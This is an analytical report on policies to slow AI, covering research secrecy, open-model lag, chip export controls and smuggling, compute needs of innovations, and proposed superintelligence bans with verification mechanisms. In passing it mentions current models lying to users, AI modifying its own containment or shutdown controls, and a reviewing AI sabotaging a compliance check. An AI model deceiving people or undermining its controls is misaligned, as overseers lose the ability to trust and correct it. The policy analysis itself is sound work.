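Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even if a smaller company understood a rival's new method on the day the product came out, it would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving its own. In practice, the smaller company also has to run experiments to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that borrowing ideas hasn't removed the need for those experiments.

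Some ideas are also harder for a small lab to copy because innovations that depend on scale, like the transformer, show less of their benefit in small models. Many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have more compute than nearly anyone else. The best-paid researchers also tend to work at such companies, and researchers join these companies as well as leave them.

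Distillation also has limits. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models and tested them on AIME, a mathematics competition. R1 scored 79.8%, and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. Strong reasoning usually requires large-scale training by trial and error, and a company that relies on distillation still has to build the practice tasks for that training. The leading company can also refuse to sell access to its best model, which would keep rivals from distilling it.

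### How far open models trail the frontier

The lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is a more regular measure of how fast abilities spread. Most leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have less compute than the leading American companies and no official access to their methods.

| Date | What Epoch AI compared | Average or estimated lag |
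|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6–7 months |

The two overall figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI put the average gap at about 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points for January to May 2026. Eight points is also the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so a lag of four months may make open models look closer than they are. The best open-weight model in the May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, though the uncertainty on each score is larger than the difference between them.

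The result also depends on the method of counting. *How far behind are open models* sets a series of score thresholds and measures how long after the first closed model an open one crosses each. By this measure, the open model Kimi K2.5 closed a gap of about ten months when it was released, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier.

Open models' practical usefulness may have improved faster than these averages suggest. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

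Even a lag of half a year is short if an ability is dangerous. GLM 5.3, which leads the open models on cyber tasks, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at about $1,000 per attack. It also lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less. Keeping a method secret therefore delays many people's use of the resulting ability for only a limited time. The finding doesn't imply that people can train frontier models at home, because training a model takes far more compute than running one.

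### What happened when leading labs published less

Leading AI companies already limit publication voluntarily. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the lab had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) repeats their explanation that DeepMind wanted to protect its lead. The lab could delay papers it considered strategic by six months, and according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* it blocked some papers entirely. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

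Other companies disclose just as little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. Roughly Daily quotes a news article about a preprint, which found that companies based in China consistently publish more papers than American ones. The preprint didn't count blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now prefer to journals, so it may overstate how much American companies withhold.

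If secrecy were very effective, the lag should have grown after 2025. On Epoch AI's index it rose from three months to four, which is too small a change to mean much. The lags of six or seven months found later in 2026 are for narrower sets of tasks, so they aren't evidence of a longer overall lag. Progress at the frontier has also sped up, so the same lag may now represent a larger difference in ability. Ho tentatively attributes the steady lag to a difference in compute that has not changed much. Chip shortages in China, which have nothing to do with publication, may also affect the lag.

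DeepMind's experience gives little reason to think that secrecy protects a lead. By August 2026 the lab had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines, according to Fortune (2026). Delaying its papers probably did not cause these setbacks, and DeepMind might have done worse if it had published everything. But any advantage the policy gave it was too small to offset its other problems.

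Secrecy also harms people who aren't competing with the leading labs. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI tools for science, doubted that DeepMind would release a system as valuable as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, thinks where companies publish matters less than whether they release enough code, data or trained parameters for others to check their work. A legal ban would make it harder to check that work, including claims that a model is safe.

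### Slowing rivals and slowing the frontier

A publication ban could keep followers a few months further behind without slowing the leader, because the lab that made the discovery can use it immediately. That delay would matter more to people worried about dangerous models becoming widespread than to those worried about the most capable model.

Withholding methods would slow the frontier if the leading labs depended on one another's ideas. Suppose progress requires ten discoveries in sequence, and each takes six months once the researchers understand the one before. With open publication, they take 60 months. If methods are withheld and a different lab makes each discovery, needing four months to reproduce the previous one first, the nine reproductions add 36 months, and progress slows by more than a third. If a single lab makes all ten, secrecy adds no delay.

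While spending on chips keeps rising, even the slower case would delay a hundredfold gain in effective compute by only about four months, as would the 40% slowdown based on stem cell research.

A new law would also add less than that, because the leading companies already keep their most valuable methods to themselves. It would mainly silence universities and the Chinese companies that still publish. The leading companies would lose some of the ideas they can now get from that research and from open models, but they could still use everything their own staff discovered. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic happened while all the leading companies were disclosing little about how they trained their models.

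Strict secrecy could even encourage the leading companies to do more research. Ho writes that research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, and rivals that copy a discovery avoid much of that cost. If a ban slowed copying, each discovery would earn its owner more money before others caught up, and investors would have more reason to fund the next one.

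## What controls on AI chips do, and whether they slow research

Hardware controls restrict chips, while a publication ban leaves companies free to buy as many as they can afford. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides direct evidence of what such controls do. But American officials wanted to hold back one country, and nobody has yet used chip controls to slow AI everywhere.

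### Why chips are easier to control than methods

Governments can control chips more easily than ideas, partly because so few companies make chips. Barnett points out that only a handful of suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, so governments could watch those suppliers as well as TSMC and ASML. He doubts anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without enormous factories, because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

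The rapid growth of AI hardware makes control of chip factories more valuable. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continues, chips installed over the next year will make up about 70% of the capacity that exists at the end of it. A government that tracked every new chip from today would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute within a year, even if it never found the old chips. The untracked chips could still be enough for a secret training run.

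*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips rather than searching for hidden data centres. A secret site may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

Chip controls limit training much more effectively than use. Barnett notes that a trained model can run on a cluster of only a few chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

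### How the main chip controls work

Under American rules, a seller needs an export licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send chips above a set performance threshold to a restricted country. The licence applies at the moment of sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to check where a chip goes afterwards, or to stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips.

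A company that can't import a chip can rent one in another country and use it over the internet. A limit on remote access requires data centres, or the firms that supply them, to find out who is renting the chips.

Somebody has to check the entries in a chip registry, and Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do it. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would need permission to enter, but no new technology. Chips could also be located roughly by having them answer messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds can't be in Beijing. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

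Under a training threshold, how closely anyone needs to watch a cluster depends on its size. If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, it performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the draft treaty's threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take:

16 H100s: 10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

10,000 H100s: 10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or about three days

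A cluster at the treaty's 16-chip limit therefore needs little supervision, but the owner of a large one could break the rule in a few days. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting" for large sites. Under this scheme, the operator logs every job and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, while inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs.

Developers could try to get round a limit on cluster size by linking several small clusters. To counter this, regulators could restrict how much data can leave each cluster. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow connection to the outside. That connection is fast enough to send text to users, but too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing the developers' code.

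Governments have so far relied mainly on export licences. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most of the verification methods they reviewed would take years to develop, and argued that physical inspections could often be used instead.

### How Chinese companies got restricted chips

China has gotten around the export controls on a large scale. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. By comparison, he thinks only about 40,000 Nvidia H200s have entered mainland China since the American government began allowing their sale there in December 2025.

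Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia and a government could not agree for months on whether the 50,000 chips were missing, which is a good reason to create a registry of chips.

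Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The mismatch isn't proof, since two customs offices may record the same goods differently. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used government and company records to trace other likely routes, including purchases by Chinese universities.

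The legal rental market was large too. ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October 2026 that China's remote access to foreign chips was equivalent to about 1 million H100s that year and might reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS had started to map this market by August, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

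### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026 the United States moved to close the rental route. BIS (2026) described the aim as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The law firm's guide Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, or in certain other countries.
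- Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Suppliers need a licence to send the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to accept advanced designs from certain foreign companies without a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

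The rule tightened controls on hardware but repealed export controls on one kind of information, the trained parameters of AI models. The Biden administration had introduced those controls in January 2025, and its successor had declined to enforce them.

### How much the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories

The effect of the controls on Chinese AI progress is uncertain because there is no good comparison group. Chinese companies kept releasing open models only a few months behind the frontier, but they might have been closer with more chips. A shortage was clear by July 2026, when Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

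The clearest sign of slower model releases comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all access to overseas computing. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule could push that release into 2027, but it came too late to have caused much of the original delay.

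Moonshot's figure is a worst-case forecast. A longer time between releases also wouldn't necessarily slow progress by the same proportion, since each release might be a bigger improvement. If Moonshot lost half its compute, and its compute then resumed growing at the worldwide rate, it would stay about seven months behind its old path. Its rate of progress would halve permanently only if its compute kept growing more slowly.

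*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, projects how the difference in compute might develop under two policies. One is strict enforcement, and the other is a looser policy that would let Chinese firms rent chips from American cloud companies. The figures show how many times as much compute the United States would have as China.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
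|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

If Chinese chip output grows slowly, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with about 30% of the compute they would have in 2030 under the looser policy. That is a delay of about a year at the recent rate of growth in worldwide compute. If Chinese output grows quickly, the delay is about five months. That worldwide growth may slow by 2030, and the same shortage would then mean a longer delay.

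Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. If strict enforcement turned slow growth in Chinese chip output into fast growth, the projections above would put the American advantage in 2030 at fivefold, no larger than under looser controls with slow growth. Critics of the controls would need to show an effect that large. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But patents are an early sign at best, and the new rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. The CoCom controls never led the Soviet Union to build a competitive chip industry, but China has far more money and manufacturing experience than the Soviet Union had.

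Export controls mostly move chips from one user to another, which is the larger problem for anyone who wants to slow AI worldwide. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centres were looking for American customers within a week of the new rule. The price of renting a B300, an advanced Nvidia chip, fell 7% between the end of October and November 24. American developers can now rent chips that Chinese developers would have used, which helps preserve an American lead but does not slow the leading developers.

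Controls on AI chips could help slow AI indirectly. Rhodium Group describes an argument, which it associates with Anthropic, that the United States can accept limits on the speed of its own AI development only if China slows down too. On this view, controls on China make restraint at home possible. But they don't guarantee it, and the lead they give the United States could just as easily encourage American companies to go faster.

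### How much compute AI discoveries have needed

Hardware controls would do more to slow AI if they also slowed the search for better methods. The most direct evidence on this is Barnett's 2025 study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose makers described their training in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the original paper and the combined speed of the chips the researchers used. The table gives some examples, with the hardware converted into H100s.

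| Innovation | Purpose | Operations (FLOP) | Equivalent H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Runs part of the transformer faster | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling, 2022 | Divides compute between model size and data | 1 × 10^23 | Not known |
| ZeRO, 2019 | Saves memory when many chips train one model | Negligible | 50 |
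| PTD-P, 2021 | Spreads training over thousands of chips | Negligible | 480 |

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations various caps would have allowed. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of 8 H100s. He concludes from these counts that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. He also expects American export controls to have little effect on algorithmic progress in rival countries, because they already have enough hardware for this research.

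Caps on operations and caps on the number of chips stop different work. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could test them without training a whole model. No cap on operations would have blocked these nine, but several of them needed dozens or hundreds of chips at once.

A simple count also gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues found that two mattered most, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. The GPT-2 cap would have allowed the original transformer experiments but blocked the ones behind Chinchilla scaling.

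The 8-chip result is probably too high, because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and the missing ones include 10 of the 12 that used more than 10^22 FLOP. Researchers could still have done some of this work slowly. At 40% of peak speed, 8 H100s would take about a year to perform the 10^23 FLOP behind Chinchilla scaling.

### Why the caps may bite later

Early innovations took little compute. Among those that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A limit of 8 H100s would then stop most innovations in their current form.

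Part of this growth may have occurred simply because researchers had more chips and used them. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner or let their machines run for longer. Barnett therefore thinks his count overstates the effect of a cap.

Other gaps in the data, by contrast, make the study understate how much computing power research needs. It counts only the experiments in the published papers, so it omits failures, early attempts and much of the later testing that shows whether a method still works in a large model. The missing tests could matter a lot because, according to people in the industry cited by Scher, many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. A laboratory limited to 8 chips might invent a useful method but never find out that it works in large models.

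The study also leaves out post-training and everything closed laboratories developed in secret. In 2025, Barnett thought post-training research might need less compute, but he warned that this could change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). His estimates are therefore a weak guide to reasoning models and agents.

### What happens if research depends on compute

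*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would follow if experiments were the main limit on research. It uses the innovation model described earlier but replaces research effort with the compute available for experiments. It measures AI ability by time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI can complete half the time.

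In this model, slower growth in compute holds back AI ability in two ways, because developers train smaller models and discover fewer improvements. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon (the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate) also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. An AI with a one-month time horizon would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

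They tested one part of the theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found the roughly steady relationship between training compute and time horizon that it predicts. But the theory assumes that research depends on compute, and they say this assumption rules out rapid progress from AI doing research on fixed hardware. METR found that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, which makes that assumption harder to accept as a complete description, though Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly.

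The table uses the model to compare chip controls with research bans by how long effective compute would take to rise a hundredfold. It uses the earlier rates for rising spending, with training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold. "Half speed" means that training compute takes twice as long to grow by any given amount, which is about 2.2-fold growth a year.

| Policy | Years for a hundredfold rise |
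|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.7 |
| Perfect research ban, compute keeps growing | 2.9 |
| Compute grows at half speed, research unaffected | 2.4 |
| Compute grows at half speed, research slows equally | 3.4 |
| Compute frozen, research unaffected | 4.2 |
| Compute frozen, research limited by compute | About 16 |

The last figure assumes λ and β are both one half, as in the earlier example, so discoveries become steadily harder while the compute for experiments stays the same. With other values, the figure could easily be half or several times as large. Even if research continued unaffected, freezing compute would cause a longer delay than a perfect research ban that let spending keep rising. But no government has come close to freezing training compute, and American controls haven't stopped its growth even in China.

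*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for missing compute. In a version of its model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they can't make up for it at all. This result depends heavily on whether researchers need experiments of that size, and four companies is a small sample. If smaller experiments are informative enough, research could continue under tight chip controls, especially once AI systems do most of the research.

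### Side effects of chip controls

Controls on chips also harm ordinary users. People who wanted to subscribe to Kimi K3 had to wait, and a worldwide limit on chips would probably make AI services scarcer or more expensive everywhere. A limit on large training runs would do less harm, since the regime that Barnett describes would let people keep using existing models. However, he warns that if governments didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch chips off, and people would then lose the use of those models too.

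Countries outside the dispute can also lose money. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). The American rule put projects that relied on Chinese customers at risk, along with the lenders who had financed them.

A shortage of chips seems to have pushed Chinese researchers towards methods that need less compute. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them on small devices. They also counted forks, which are copies of a public software project that programmers make in order to change it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per language-model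 project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American ones. The difference is consistent with the controls having driven Chinese developers towards open models, but Jin and colleagues call it an association, and other events could have contributed.

Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, perform as well as models with two to three trillion. If Chinese companies publish such methods, developers everywhere can use them, including those with plenty of chips. Export controls may therefore have added a little to the algorithmic progress that a research ban would try to stop.

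Controls can also make AI hardware harder to track. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners of AI supercomputers may have become more secretive to avoid American scrutiny, especially if they used smuggled chips. Anyone enforcing a later treaty would have to find those machines.

### Hardware controls and research restrictions compared

| | Hardware controls | Research restrictions |
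|---|---|---|
| Speed of effect | Slow the growth of compute within months, but existing chips keep running | Can disrupt research within a year, but known methods remain usable |
| Leakage | Large so far, through smuggling and rental | Unknown for AI, and one leak can reach everyone |
| Visibility | High for large data centres, lower for scattered chips | Low, especially inside companies |
| Reversibility | Officials can lift a control quickly, but a rival chip industry would remain | Projects can restart, but people may have left the field |
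| Decay over time | Better methods and new chip suppliers weaken fixed limits | Rediscovery, growing compute and automated research weaken a ban |

Leaks undermine a research ban more than smuggling undermines chip controls in one important respect. Someone who smuggles 1,000 chips into China supplies only those chips and has to take the same risk again to supply more, while a researcher who leaks a method supplies it to every laboratory that can read it. Smuggling and rental provide almost 50% of Chinese compute, which looks terrible for hardware controls, but a research ban that let half its secrets leak would hardly work at all.

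Barnett argues that few people can advance the frontier of AI research. This helps enforcement, at least while people still do most of the research, because a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might find it hard to hide their absence. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, although some researchers might move to countries that refused to cooperate.

Governments can change chip policy quickly, so it is flexible but unreliable. The United States announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, abandoned it in May, allowed H200 sales to China in December, and tightened the rules again in November 2026. Companies that expect another reversal have reason to stockpile chips and wait.

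Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a method. Barnett considers losing track of existing chips difficult but possible to reverse, since inspectors could still find many of them with enough political support. This is a strong argument for restricting research early, if the restrictions prevent discoveries. Restrictions that only delay the publication of discoveries lose most of that benefit.

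Chip limits and research bans also each lose effectiveness faster without the other. A chip limit that slowed research even moderately would stay effective for longer than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress imply. A research ban could slow hardware growth only by discouraging investors.

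## What current proposals would ban, and how compliance could be checked

Three bills and a draft treaty would forbid some kinds of AI development outright. Some would ban AI systems with certain abilities, others would ban certain kinds of research, and most would add rules on chips. None was in force in early December 2026.

### The draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty is the only one of the four that puts tight limits on both chips and research. Scher and colleagues wrote it for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Developers could train models freely up to 10^22 FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not use more than 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that upper limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another with that much compute.

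The treaty also separates banned research from controlled research, which stays legal but which inspectors monitor. Scher explains these categories in his later paper on verification. The ban would mainly cover work likely to improve the most capable general-purpose models, and perhaps the design of better AI chips. It would also cover research that could make the treaty harder to enforce, such as methods for training one model at many separate sites. Scher's paper doesn't specify exactly where the line should fall, so it is hard to say how much of today's AI research would become illegal.

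Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state benefits if anyone builds a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to ban it. That argument works only on governments that expect to lose control of AI. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

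### The American bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would mainly ban systems. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is broader than the usual meaning because it includes AI that only equals people. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution.

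The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, lend some support to Reason's objection that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. They write that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts.

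The sponsors' summary contains no separate ban on research. During the pause, a university could apparently keep publishing better training methods, and companies could keep buying chips. If compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers would have 225 times as much effective compute at the end of a two-year pause on training as at the start. The real increase would be smaller, partly because researchers could not test their methods in new large models during the pause. In March, Sanders introduced a separate bill that would limit the hardware. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards.

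Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that repeatedly improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. As Stan describes it, the ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license training, regulate the advanced chips labs use, and receive reports from independent auditors inside every frontier lab. The bill would presumably let human researchers keep improving AI methods, but it might outlaw the kind of automated research that has sped up Anthropic's work.

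A milder proposal would only measure automated research. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers how much AI work they complete without human review. A government would need figures like these to enforce Khanna's ban, so the two bills could complement each other.

Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill say it would hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all promised to pause or stop development if their safeguards fall behind. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

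Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Khanna had released only a summary of his bill by late September. Any American bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The British bill

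The British bill comes closer to a research ban. ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The draft text of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed one could go to prison for life. A company could be liable for £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

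The draft also makes it a crime to work on AI that carries out AI research with "material autonomy", which means that the AI influences the goals or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A laboratory whose staff gave these approvals could apparently let AI do the rest of the research.

Another provision covers work designed to make autonomous AI better at cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, or developing dangerous technology such as weapons. If a model became materially better at one of these, a court would presume that its developers had run a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. General improvements often make a model better at hacking too, so this presumption could apply to much of frontier development. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developers hadn't properly considered the risk, or had gone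 ahead when a reasonable person would have stopped.

The government has declined to support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. Bills introduced by individual MPs very rarely become law.

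| Proposal | Limits on systems | Limits on research | Limits on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | No new training above 10^24 FLOP | Bans some research and monitors more | Keeps all but the smallest clusters in monitored sites |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | No separate ban | Export controls |
| Khanna's bill | Bans self-improving models until an agency approves them | Mainly affects automated research | New rules on advanced chips |
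| British bill | Bans superintelligence | Bans automated AI research and work to improve four abilities | Records who uses compute, with no cap |

### What inspectors could and could not see

Scher used the draft treaty as an example to study how governments could check that a research ban was working. Small experiments are the hardest to find. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than 8 H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

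Larger-scale tests are easier to detect because researchers need large clusters to find out whether an idea still works in large models, and governments that tracked chips would already be monitoring those clusters. Efficiency techniques that don't need such tests would be harder to detect.

Governments could also check compliance by monitoring people. Estimates of how many they would need to monitor range from thousands, if only technical staff at frontier companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer and chip company employee does. Scher thinks tens of thousands is reasonable, because few people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

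The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, review of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
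| The spread of dangerous resources | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from being built or copied |

Several of the proposed checks have precedents. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have worked full-time at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member country, but none has used this right. A similar power in an AI treaty might also go unused if governments feared that an accusation would damage diplomatic relations.

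**Whistleblowers.** Governments would set up secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects and could offer rewards, or asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The model is an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Large projects are the most exposed. If each of 200 people on a project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 87%:

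1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

The true chance would be lower in a country where people feared for their families, or in a project that had chosen its staff for loyalty.

**Code review at declared laboratories.** The treaty would bar companies such as OpenAI from doing frontier research but let them keep serving their existing models. An AI system would read the companies' code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would need to confirm that the review took place every time, and that the reviewing AI was competent and had no reason to sabotage the check.

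**Review of large training runs.** Developers would submit the code for large training runs before using a monitored cluster. Inspectors or their software would check it for new methods relevant to frontier AI. Nobody could then use a secretly discovered method on the world's largest clusters. This may be the most promising of the three for slowing AI, because it doesn't require catching the discovery when it happens. But governments would need to know where the large clusters are, so a research ban would require some of the same measures as hardware control.

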